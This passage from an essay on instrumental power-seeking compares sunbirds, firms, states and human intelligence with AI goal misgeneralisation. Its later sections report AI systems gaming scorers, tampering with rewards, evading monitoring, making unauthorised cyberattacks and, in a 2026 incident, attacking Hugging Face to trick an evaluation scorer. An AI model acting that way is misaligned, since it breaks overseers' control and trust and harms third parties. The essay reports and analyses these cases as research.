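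Suppose that undefended flowers hold 2 microlitres and that defending them would raise this to 3. Foraging time falls from 3.87 hours to 2.58, so the bird can sit for an extra 1.29 hours. Sitting uses 0.6 kilocalories an hour less than foraging, which saves about 0.78 kilocalories. Chasing uses 2.6 kilocalories an hour more than sitting. The saving therefore pays for 0.3 hours of chasing, or 18 minutes. In general, the longest defence that pays is

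minutes per day = 107 × (1/V_undefended − 1/V_defended)

where each V is the nectar per flower in microlitres.

| Nectar per flower, undefended and defended (microlitres) | Foraging time saved (hours) | Longest defence that pays (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3.87 | 54 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.29 | 18 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.65 | 9 |

Gill and Wolf found that a typical territory took about 17 minutes a day to defend. Defence is well worth it in the top row, barely worth it in the middle row and not worth it in the bottom row, even though the bottom row has the largest increase in nectar per flower. Once undefended flowers hold more than about 6.3 microlitres, 17 minutes of defence can't be worth it however much nectar the territory gains, because a bird that can already fill itself in an hour has little foraging time left to save.

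The near match between 17 and 18 is weak evidence, because it depends on choosing the middle row and because Gill and Wolf estimated the energy costs partly from equations for other birds. The change in behaviour between years is better evidence. Their 1979 follow-up, *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors*, compared the dry summer of 1973 with the wetter one of 1975. Territorial males, observed mostly in 1973, lost 8 percent of their potential nectar to rivals, while males without territories, observed mostly in 1975, lost between 36 and 46 percent.

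Despite losses of that size, the birds generally left the flowers undefended in 1975. The males still got 2.7 microlitres a flower. By the earlier model, a defended flower would have had to yield between 4.0 and 5.5 microlitres to justify the effort, and even with no rivals the average would have been only 4.4. On occasional days the undefended yield fell to between 1 and 1.5 microlitres, and some birds then became territorial. Gill and Wolf mostly watched the two groups in different years, so something else about those years could have mattered, but the day-to-day changes also suggest that birds defend flowers when the undefended yield is low.

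Researchers have experimented on hummingbirds, which live in much the same way in the Americas. Stanford University's *Optimally Foraging Hummers* describes work by Lynn Carpenter, David Paton and Mark Hixon on rufous hummingbirds, which set up feeding territories during their long migration. When half the flowers in one territory were covered, its owner enlarged it. By contrast, Armstrong found that defending food didn't explain the territories of breeding male calliope hummingbirds. He closed off all the nectar in these territories to see whether the males would leave or change their behaviour. This is the simplest form of the stopping test, because it removes the territory's supposed purpose. A territory without flowers would still be useful to a male if it attracted mates.

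So the sunbird seeks control as a means in one sense, since its effort closely follows the benefit. But it presumably doesn't calculate its energy budget. Natural selection probably gave it a rule for responding to the state of the flowers, which it follows where a person would reason. The bird would pass the stopping test without meeting Bostrom's condition that the agent be intelligent enough to see what would help it.

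The sunbird's restraint also depends on the fact that it can't store much nectar, so extra flowers soon become worthless to it. But a person can turn surplus grain into money, and money into land or soldiers, so they may be able to acquire far more before the extra stops being useful.

### Firms and the people who run them

A firm can store its surplus indefinitely, and economists usually treat profit as its only final goal. Growth is then a means to profit. A bigger steelworks may make each tonne more cheaply, and a larger buyer can bargain for lower prices. If profit were its only final goal, a firm would grow as long as growth raised profits and would hand the rest of its money to its owners.

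The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that managers often won't pay free cash flow out to the firm's owners. Free cash flow is the money left after a firm has paid for every project worth more than it costs. Suppose a firm has 100 million dollars left, and its owners could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere at similar risk. The best remaining project would use all of it and bring in 5 million a year forever. That income is worth 50 million to the owners, so they lose 50 million if the firm goes ahead, but the manager then runs a larger company. Jensen notes that growth increases the resources under managers' control and that their pay tends to rise with sales. Growth also creates new posts, which matter in firms that reward middle managers by promoting them.

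Jensen's main example is the American oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. The companies had far more cash than they could invest profitably. Many kept spending heavily on exploration although the average return was below their cost of capital, and some bought businesses in retailing, office equipment and mining. Jensen counts these purchases among the least successful of the decade, and attributes their failure partly to bad luck and partly to oil executives' lack of knowledge of the other industries.

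Such growth may serve the manager's goals even though it is a failure of instrumental reasoning for the firm. It is therefore misleading to count a sprawling company as an agent that seeks power as a means to profit when people inside it are seeking power at the expense of profit. Those people may in turn want power as a means or for its own sake. If an executive stops expanding the company once his pay depends on the share price instead of on sales, he wanted size for the money. If he keeps expanding it even when that lowers his pay, he probably likes running a big company.

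Later evidence suggests that many managers mainly want to keep their positions. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994) studied eleven firms that received large sums by winning or settling lawsuits. Managers tended to keep the money in the firm instead of returning it to shareholders, and often spent it on acquisitions. Blanchard and colleagues thought the managers were trying to ensure that their firms survived as independent companies with themselves in charge. Eleven firms are a small sample, but lawsuit windfalls are unusually good for testing what managers want, because they add cash without improving the firm's investment opportunities.

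Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) studied how managers behaved after some American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. The laws made managers' jobs safer by weakening one of the main threats to those who waste money. Jensen's argument suggests that the protected managers should have built empires. Instead, they paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, while productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers may prefer a quiet life. As in the finding about autonomy, people who had become secure didn't use their security to get more power.

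Selection can still fill an economy with large, fast-growing firms even when few managers want growth. The economist Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950 that firms survive competition if their practices happen to be profitable, whether or not anyone chose those practices for that reason. If large firms survive recessions better than small ones, most old firms will be large. Someone who looked only at the survivors would overestimate how much firms in general had wanted to grow.

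### States with nobody to call for help

The most complete argument that an agent will seek power purely as a means concerns states. The political scientist John Mearsheimer set it out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), and it rests on five assumptions:

1. No authority stands above states to protect them from one another.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack the others.
3. No state can be certain what another intends, now or later.
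4. The main goal of great powers is to survive.
5. Great powers are rational, and consider how others will respond to what they do.

Each state has grounds for fear because others are able to attack and might want to, and it must look after itself because it has nobody to call for help. A state that is stronger than its neighbours is less likely to be attacked and more likely to win if it is. It can't tell how much strength it will need in thirty years, when a poor neighbour may have grown rich. Mearsheimer concludes that great powers look for chances to gain power at one another's expense. His argument doesn't assume that states are aggressive or that their leaders enjoy conquest. He also concludes that the safest position is to dominate one's region, and he thinks the oceans make it practically impossible to dominate the world.

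Mearsheimer's argument applies whatever a state's other goals are, because a conquered state can't pursue them. It implies that a communist republic and a Catholic monarchy would behave alike. This is instrumental convergence in the strict sense, since states with different goals all need to survive to pursue them, and they seek power to survive. But he uses "power" to mean military strength relative to rivals, together with the wealth and population behind it. One state can gain that kind of power only if others lose it, which isn't true of ability in general.

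Defensive realists, such as Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Stephen Walt, accept most of this argument but conclude that a rational state that wants to survive will usually stop well short of dominating its region. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz argued that states care first about keeping their position, because a state that becomes too strong frightens the others into arming and joining forces. After Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898, Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and from 1914 it fought Germany beside both of them.

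Both sides can agree on the logic and disagree only about how likely a state's rivals are to combine against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 90 percent chance of surviving the next fifty years if it does nothing. If it seizes a neighbour, the chance rises to 97 percent if its rivals remain divided and falls to 60 percent if they combine. Seizing the neighbour then makes the state safer only if the probability that its rivals combine is below 19 percent. If its chance of surviving without acting were 75 percent instead, that threshold would be 59 percent. So a less secure state should take more risks than a safer one, even though both want to survive.

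Mearsheimer answers that rivals often fail to combine in time, because each hopes that another will do the fighting. He also cites a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, in which the side that started the war won 39. Prussia supports his view. It fought Denmark, Austria and France between 1864 and 1871, won each time and became the German Empire. The count is less persuasive, because governments tend to start the wars they expect to win, so their record is little evidence of how they would have done in the wars they decided against. A victory can also leave a state with more enemies than before. Bismarck largely avoided further expansion in Europe after 1871. Mearsheimer attributes this to the danger that more conquests would have united the other powers against Germany, and in doing so he concedes a good deal to the defensive realists.

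The answer also depends on military technology. Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that a state can make itself safe without frightening others when defending is easier than attacking and others can see which one it is preparing for. For example, a state with a mountain border can build forts, while a state on a plain may have only an army that could also invade. Similarly, how much the sunbird tries to control depends on how much effort it takes to keep others out.

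Real states also expand when it does nothing for their survival. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder blamed much of this on groups within the state. An admiral wants ships, a steelmaker wants orders and a colonial official wants a larger colony, and each supports the others' plans in return for support of his own. The country ends up with more enemies than any of them intended. This is Jensen's problem on a larger scale, and an empire can therefore be better evidence of what these groups want than of what the state needs. Selection also makes the evidence harder to interpret. States that neglected their armies sometimes disappeared, as Poland did when Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it between 1772 and 1795, so the states that remain would look well armed even if nobody in them had reasoned as Mearsheimer describes.

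His argument stops working if a strong enough authority stands above the parties. In 1835 the state of Ohio and the Territory of Michigan both claimed a strip of land around Toledo and called out their militias. President Andrew Jackson removed Michigan's governor, and Congress gave Toledo to Ohio and compensated Michigan with land further north. Since then neither has needed an army to protect itself from the other, even though neither can be certain what the other wants. Similarly, a householder who fears burglars doesn't need to control her neighbours, because she can call the police. A group can also serve as the authority without a ruler, as the members of a forager band do.

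The argument also fails without rivals, which Bostrom's does not require. A state needs strength for its security only because others might attack, whereas resources are useful to almost any agent, even one that is alone. A country with no neighbours would have no use for an army, but it would still want coal, and nobody would be there to stop it from taking all the coal.

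## Whether greater intelligence makes people seek more power

A country with no neighbours could take all the coal because nobody could stop it. Someone much cleverer than everyone around her would also be hard to stop, though not as hard as that country. She might see more uses for power, as Bostrom expects, but she might also see more of its drawbacks and more ways to do without it.

It is hard to measure directly whether more intelligent people seek more power. Researchers have instead measured how well these people cooperate, which positions they reach and how consistently they stick to a plan.

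### How cleverer people play a game of trust

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested whether intelligence affects how people treat a partner they are likely to meet again. They gave 130 students a test of abstract reasoning and split them at about the median score. On a later day, the 66 higher scorers played a game among themselves, and so did the 64 lower scorers. The researchers didn't tell the students how they had been grouped.

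The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players chose whether to cooperate or defect. Each got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round, there was a 75 percent chance that the same two people would play again. Otherwise, everyone got a new partner.

For about the first 20 rounds, the two groups cooperated about equally often. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 percent among the higher scorers, but stayed at about 40 percent among the lower scorers. Proto and colleagues also cite earlier work by Jones, who compared experiments at different universities and found that cooperation rose by 5 to 8 percent for every 100 points in a university's average SAT score. That evidence is weaker, because the students at those universities differed in many other ways.

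Proto and colleagues also tested whether the higher scorers cooperated more because they were nicer people. They had another 110 students play with only a 50 percent chance of another round, which makes a partner's future goodwill worth less. People who cooperate out of kindness would presumably still do so, but the higher scorers cooperated about as little as the lower scorers, except in one session.

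The payoffs help to explain why. Suppose that every partner either always defects or cooperates until someone defects. With a cooperative partner, a player who uses the same strategy earns an average of 67 points more than she would by always defecting if the chance of another round is 75 percent, but only 21 more if it is 50 percent. With a partner who always defects, she earns 13 points less in either case. Cooperating is therefore the better strategy in the longer games if more than 16 percent of partners are cooperative, and in the shorter games if more than 38 percent are.

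Proto and colleagues also estimated which strategies the students were using in their last five games.

| Chance of another round | Group | Share who always defected | Strategy that earned more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Higher scorers | 4% | Cooperating until the partner defects |
| 75% | Lower scorers | 44% | Cooperating until the partner defects |
| 50% | Higher scorers | 60% | Almost no difference |
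| 50% | Lower scorers | 77% | Always defecting |

The higher scorers almost stopped using constant defection where it was a mistake, but most of them used it where it cost them nothing.

Two other results also count against kindness as the explanation. When Proto and colleagues asked some of the students whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. In other sessions, the researchers sorted students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. The more agreeable students began about 10 percentage points more cooperative, but that gap shrank with experience, whereas the gap linked to intelligence was absent at first and grew.

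Much of the gap came from small lapses. Lower scorers were more likely to defect just after a round in which both players had cooperated, giving up a profitable arrangement for two extra points. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. Small differences in how often players lapse add up over several rounds. As an invented example, if each of two players has a 2 percent chance of lapsing in any round, both will still be cooperating after three more rounds 89 percent of the time. With a 10 percent chance, that drops to 53 percent. In two other games, where breaking the arrangement brought no immediate gain, higher and lower scorers kept to it about equally well.

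So intelligence seems to have helped these students get what they wanted, which was mostly points. The cleverer students did not take advantage of the others. In sessions that mixed the two groups, the lower scorers cooperated more than they did among themselves, and the two groups' earnings converged. But players had little to gain from betrayal. Each point was worth 0.4 pence, so a player who betrayed a cooperative partner gained less than a penny in that round.

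With a 75 percent chance of another round and a partner who never forgives, betrayal would earn more than cooperation if the reward for it rose from 50 points to more than 117. If cleverer people follow such incentives more accurately, they should be more reliable partners when betrayal would leave them worse off, but less reliable when they would gain from it, unless their scruples stop them.

The students in these sessions mostly didn't know how clever their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues report that when players did know, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell, because cleverer players put less trust in less able partners. They also used the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to agree but each prefers a different agreement. When the two agreements were not very unequal, cleverer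 players tried to force the one they preferred, and coordination broke down.

This is the closest that participants in any of these experiments came to seeking power over someone else. It is also closer to the situation of enhanced people, whose neighbours would often know or guess that they were enhanced. Still, pushing for a better deal in a laboratory is very different from trying to control people's lives.

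### Who reaches high office

Outside the laboratory, more intelligent people are somewhat more likely to lead. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 independent samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. The correlation rose to 0.27 after a correction for the narrow range of intelligence in many samples, which hides part of any relationship. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.27 means that the more intelligent of two people picked at random would be the better leader about 59 percent of the time.

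Some of the link between intelligence and leadership may depend on how intelligent people seem rather than how intelligent they are. Judge and colleagues found a stronger correlation when studies measured perceived intelligence than when they used written tests. Followers may assume that someone in charge must be clever, or may choose a leader because he sounds clever.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used unusually complete data. It linked the records of more than 200,000 candidates in Swedish elections to the cognitive tests that men born between 1951 and 1980 took when they enlisted for military service, usually at 18. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations (roughly 10 IQ points) above the average man, and members of parliament scored about 0.84 (roughly 13 points) above him. Family privilege explains only part of this, because the gap between elected politicians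 and their siblings was 70 percent as large as the gap between those politicians and the population.

None of this shows that clever people want office more, because holding office depends on being chosen by others as well as on seeking or accepting it. Suppose one person in a hundred seeks office in both the cleverer half of the population and the other half. If 30 percent of candidates from the cleverer half succeed and 10 percent of those from the other half do, three-quarters of officeholders will come from the cleverer half, even though both halves sought office at the same rate.

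In Sweden, ability seems to matter more for who wins office than for who stands, partly because parties tend to put their most able candidates at the top of the list. Dal Bó and colleagues calculated a measure of earning power that compares people of similar age, education and line of work, and covers both women and men. Losing candidates were only 0.19 standard deviations above the population average, while elected councillors were 0.58 above it, mayors about 1 and members of parliament 1.4. Even standing for election is an imperfect sign of wanting office, since someone at the bottom of a party list may only have wanted to help a friend fill it.

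Politicians also have different reasons for wanting office. Most Swedish councillors are paid only for the time they spend in meetings, and earlier research on Swedish politics suggests that people enter it mainly because they care about policy or enjoy the company. Local parties with almost no chance of winning a full-time post still attract candidates who are cleverer than the average resident. A councillor who wants to change policy wants some power, but may want it only over a local issue such as bus routes.

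Dal Bó and colleagues found that doctors had the highest intelligence scores of any profession they compared, and that lawyers and academic social scientists also outscored mayors. If intelligence strongly increased the wish to govern, we might expect more of the cleverest people to go into politics. These professionals aren't necessarily indifferent to power, however. Lammers and colleagues found that people mostly want power for the autonomy it gives them, and a senior doctor has much of that autonomy without ruling anyone, as well as status and a good income.

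Jorim Tielbeek and colleagues studied the DNA of tens of thousands of people and found that genetic variants associated with more education tend to go with less antisocial behaviour, such as aggression and rule-breaking. This doesn't support the idea that intelligence makes people behave worse. But staying in education also depends on patience, self-control and parents' circumstances, so the link may have little to do with intelligence. Such studies are also better at detecting aggression than patient, legal efforts to gain power.

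### Whether cleverer agents are more consistent

To gain power, a person has to want it, be able to get it, and work towards it for years without undoing her own progress. The usual argument that greater intelligence is dangerous assumes that more intelligent agents are better at this sustained effort. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has suggested the opposite, that agents become more of a "hot mess" as their intelligence rises and that a single goal explains less of what they do.

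He tested the idea with a survey in 2023, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports alongside new experiments. One group of people ranked AI models, non-human creatures, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Across all these categories, the second group gave lower coherence rankings to the agents that the first group ranked as more intelligent.

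These rankings may reflect how complicated an agent looks. An ant does few things, and most people know little about ants, so "it gathers food for the colony" seems to describe one fully. A famous politician may have broken promises, changed parties and remarried, and many people will have read about it. Separate groups made the two rankings, so nobody could deliberately match one to the other, but both groups could still have been responding to the same impression of complexity.

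Having many goals is also different from being inconsistent. A woman who wants a career, children and a garden has no single goal that explains her life, yet she may divide her time sensibly between them without working against herself. Omohundro's traveller, who goes round in circles between three cities, is inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues replaced impressions with a measurement of AI models' errors. They divide error into two parts:

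Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Incoherence is measured as the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors are entirely inconsistent scores 1.

An agent's incoherence on this measure can rise without the agent becoming more erratic. Suppose an archer's arrows land on average 8 centimetres to the left of the bullseye, with a variance of 36. Her error is 64 + 36 = 100, and her incoherence is 36 percent. After a year of practice, her arrows land on average 2 centimetres to the left, with a variance of 16. She is steadier and her error has fallen to 20, but her incoherence has risen to 80 percent because her bias has shrunk even faster than her variance.

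Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, on tests that included science problems, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Even among repeated attempts at the same problem, the longer half of the attempts was more incoherent than the shorter half, although about equally accurate.

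Within one family of models, the larger ones were more coherent than the smaller ones on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Setting models to reason for longer reduced incoherence somewhat, as did combining several answers. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

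That conclusion goes well beyond the tests, which mostly measured the AI models' answers to set problems, not their goals. Mistakes can vary while the goal stays the same, as when an ambitious official tries a new scheme each year and gets something different wrong in each. The models also date from 2025, so the trend may not have continued in the much more capable ones that have appeared since.

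The prisoner's dilemma experiment gives better evidence about human consistency than the survey does, because it recorded what people did. The cleverer students stuck to their strategies more reliably. This needn't conflict with the results on AI, because the game is simple and the larger AI models were also more consistent on easy problems. Taking control of a country is a hard problem that lasts for decades, and nobody has measured whether cleverer people are more consistent at anything like it.

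### From ordinary differences to enhancement

All the human evidence compares people who already differ in intelligence, so it may not show what would happen if enhancement raised a person's intelligence. Clever people may also have had better health, calmer homes or more patient teachers. Any of these could make them easier to cooperate with, but raising someone's IQ wouldn't change her childhood. Comparing politicians with their siblings removes some of these differences, but siblings can still differ in health, friends and temperament.

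The effects of enhancement also depend on which traits it leaves unchanged. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT starts with a broad idea of intelligence that includes good judgement, charisma and the ability to understand other people, but excludes kindness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. In practice, he takes it to mean IQ. If educated people behave better mainly because they have more self-control, selecting embryos for IQ alone could raise intelligence without improving behaviour.

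Strong enhancement could also take people outside the range that anyone has studied. The table assumes the usual bell curve for IQ.

| IQ without enhancement | Gain | IQ with enhancement | People who reach that level today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 130 | 1 in 44 |
| 100 | 50 | 150 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 130 | 30 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 130 | 50 | 180 | 1 in 20 million |

Studies of ordinary people give some evidence about someone in the first row, who would have many equals, but much less about the people in the last two rows. Swedish members of parliament score about 13 IQ points above the average man, which is less than half of the smallest gain in the table. The Swedish test also gives everyone in the highest 4 percent the same top mark, so it would not distinguish a man with an IQ of 130 from a man with an IQ of 180.

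Extending a trend beyond the ordinary range of intelligence assumes that it continues in a straight line. Researchers on leadership have seldom checked whether the benefits of intelligence level off or reverse at the top. The trend towards cooperation could also level off or reverse. Cooperation benefits a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because a partner can answer a betrayal by defecting in the next round, and the higher scorers in the experiment faced partners who could retaliate this way. Someone with an IQ of 180 might often deal with people who wouldn't notice a betrayal. If the bell curve holds that far out, only about 400 people alive today have an IQ that high, and ordinary IQ tests can't reliably identify them.

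## How learned goals carry over to new situations in people and in AI

An enhanced person might learn to be honest while others can still catch her cheating, and later become able to cheat undetected. She would probably stay honest if she had come to value honesty for itself, but she might not if she had learned only that cheating leads to trouble. Nobody could tell from her earlier behavior which she had learned, because both lead to the same behavior around people who retaliate.

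AI researchers study the same problem in learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards instead of hand-written rules. They call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its trainers intended.

### A coin that moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments to show this. They are old by the standards of AI and used small agents that could only play simple games, which makes the mistake easy to see. The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a two-dimensional game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns points only for taking the coin, which is worth 10. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

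In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the trained agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Nobody had rewarded the agent for running right, but running right had always led to the coin and seems to have been easier to learn than looking for it.

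Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of the agent's path through a level. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function, and the other treats it as a device that follows a fixed pattern without any goal.

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η (eta) is how plausible each goal or pattern seemed beforehand, and the sums run over all the goals or patterns considered. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and p_agent is larger than p_device. The same method can rank possible goals by how well they explain the agent's path. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "run right" explain the path about equally well, so watching more training levels wouldn't help distinguish them.

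A score alone can make the mistake look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. Its agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it wherever it was. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about 55 percent of the time, it would lose less than 1 percent of its total reward on those levels, so training put only slight pressure on agents to learn the right goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents could find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent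 of each level. In a maze game, by contrast, agents learned to find cheese in the top right corner and kept using the location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear had become quite large.

### When a means becomes a goal

Another of Langosco and colleagues' games bears more directly on instrumental convergence, because the agent learned to pursue a means as if it were a goal. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests earn a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful, but twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

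The psychologist Gordon Allport described something similar in people in 1937, arguing that motives can become independent of the purposes they first served. His examples include a former sailor who longs for the sea and a miser who keeps adding to a useless hoard. The desire for power might develop the same way. A reformer who spends thirty years gaining influence in order to change one law may find that she still wants the influence after the law has passed. Her ambition would have begun as a case of instrumental convergence, but she would now want influence for its own sake.

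### Bad behaviour that spreads

Language models can also make mistakes of this kind. One might expect them to make fewer than the CoinRun agent, because they were trained on a large share of what people have written, while the agent had no information about the world outside its game. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model (gave an existing model some further training) on examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then behaved badly on subjects that had nothing to do with code, a result that surprised many researchers and that Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment.

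Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment in other ways, including with bad medical advice and even with unpopular tastes in art and music. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it in models without safety training and in reasoning models trained with rewards. They also compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found patterns they call misaligned personas. One of these, a "toxic persona", had the most control over the bad behaviour. On this account, a model has already learned how villains talk from its original training text, and the narrow fine-tuning makes it talk like one more often.

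In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such patterns in four models. Strengthening a single pattern made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and adjusting one could return a misaligned model almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and people using their abilities to do harm.

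Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to the idea that the model turns into a general villain. They took 822 prompts that could plausibly draw harmful answers and measured how close each one was to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and data, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose. For the original models, it was −0.07. Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result for each model, so single prompts would be harder to predict than −0.73 suggests. But the pattern held across many layers.

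Li and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with models they had only instructed to be evil. The instructed models showed no consistent relation between distance and harm. When they rewrote training examples from advice to code, or from code to advice, while keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5 percent.

These findings do not rule out the persona account. A persona strengthened by training may become active mainly when a prompt resembles the training examples, and it may behave differently from one produced by an instruction. Li and colleagues do show that the bad behaviour spreads unevenly and somewhat predictably. It is also fairly easy to reverse, at least in the cases Wang and colleagues tested, where a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

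### Cheating in training

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, but sometimes the reward itself is wrong. For example, a programming task might give full marks to any program that passes an automatic test, and a model can find a way to pass the test without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. In November 2025, a team at Anthropic reported that models which learn to cheat in this way can become misaligned more broadly, and Li and colleagues count the study among the demonstrations of emergent misalignment. The rewards had taught the models to cheat on the training tasks, so only the spread to other behaviour was misgeneralisation.

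In a later Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 tasks known to be open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model made unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to avoid monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current task. This is what Bostrom's reasoning would predict, since an agent whose goal ends with the task has little reason to outlast the task or accumulate power.

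An incident in July 2026 raised the same question outside a simulation. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, many AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the automatic scorer worked rather than stealing the answers. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

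So the agents sought information and access to get a passing mark. This is Goal Pursuit with a very small goal, and it did serious harm, though nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents wanted lasting control. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to help the group, which fits badly with a simple desire for reward.

The investigation had limits. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was missing a small part of the agents' communication. They also had to infer motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not always match what caused the behaviour.

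### What one act does to a person's next

The human evidence comes from much milder experiments, because researchers can't raise a person in 100,000 artificial worlds and then move the prize. In *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (2016), Neil Garrett and colleagues tested whether small lies lead to larger ones. Eighty volunteers saw pictures of transparent jars partly filled with pennies and estimated how much money each jar contained. In some rounds they could gain by giving a false estimate. According to the review *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, the lies that benefited the volunteers themselves grew from round to round.

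Some volunteers did the task in a brain scanner. As they went on lying for their own benefit, activity fell in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. A larger fall from one round to the next predicted a larger increase in dishonesty in the following round. Perhaps lying feels bad at first and repetition dulls the feeling, but the amygdala responds to many things besides guilt, so this interpretation is uncertain.

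The volunteers told bigger lies in the same game, whereas emergent misalignment would lead us to look for people who learn to lie in one setting and then lie in another. Other experiments also cast doubt on gradual decline as a general rule. In four studies, Nils Köbis and colleagues (*The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, 2017) found that people were more likely to commit a serious act of corruption when the opportunity came all at once than when they had worked up to it through smaller acts.

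Research on moral licensing comes closer to testing whether behaviour spreads, and it suggests that a good act can make a bad one more likely. In a study by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001), people who had first had a chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to say that a job would suit a man better than a woman. Apparently, having shown that they weren't prejudiced, they worried less about sounding as if they were. A meta-analysis by Irene Blanken and colleagues (2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a person who had just done something good would behave worse than one who hadn't about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the good act had no effect.

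Even this may be an overestimate. Published studies in the meta-analysis found larger effects than unpublished ones, as one would expect if researchers tend not to publish null results. Blanken and colleagues had also tried three times to replicate an earlier licensing experiment, and reported in 2014 that they found no effect.

Research on moral consistency finds the opposite pattern. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) found that 76 percent of Californian householders who had agreed to display a small sign about safe driving later agreed to put a large, ugly one on their lawn, compared with 17 percent of those who hadn't received the first request. Later studies of this technique have usually found much smaller effects. Paul Conway and Johanna Peetz (2012) suggested how both patterns could occur. People who thought about a past good deed abstractly, as a sign of what kind of person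 they were, tended to act consistently with it, while those who recalled the concrete details tended to act as if they had done their share.

This somewhat resembles the persona account of language models, in which a narrow lesson carries over to other situations because it acts as evidence about the model's whole character. But the effects in humans are much weaker and can go in either direction. A programmer who writes insecure code for a course on computer security doesn't begin to recommend crimes to her friends. She knows why she is writing it, and her life outside work gives her other evidence of who she is.

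The comparison is also biased against AI models, because a laboratory experiment occupies a person for an hour, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself through repeated correction. A closer human parallel would be years of service in a brutal militia, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign people to one. So the small effects in these experiments don't show that human values would resist long and thorough training in harmful behavior.

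### People and machines on the same task

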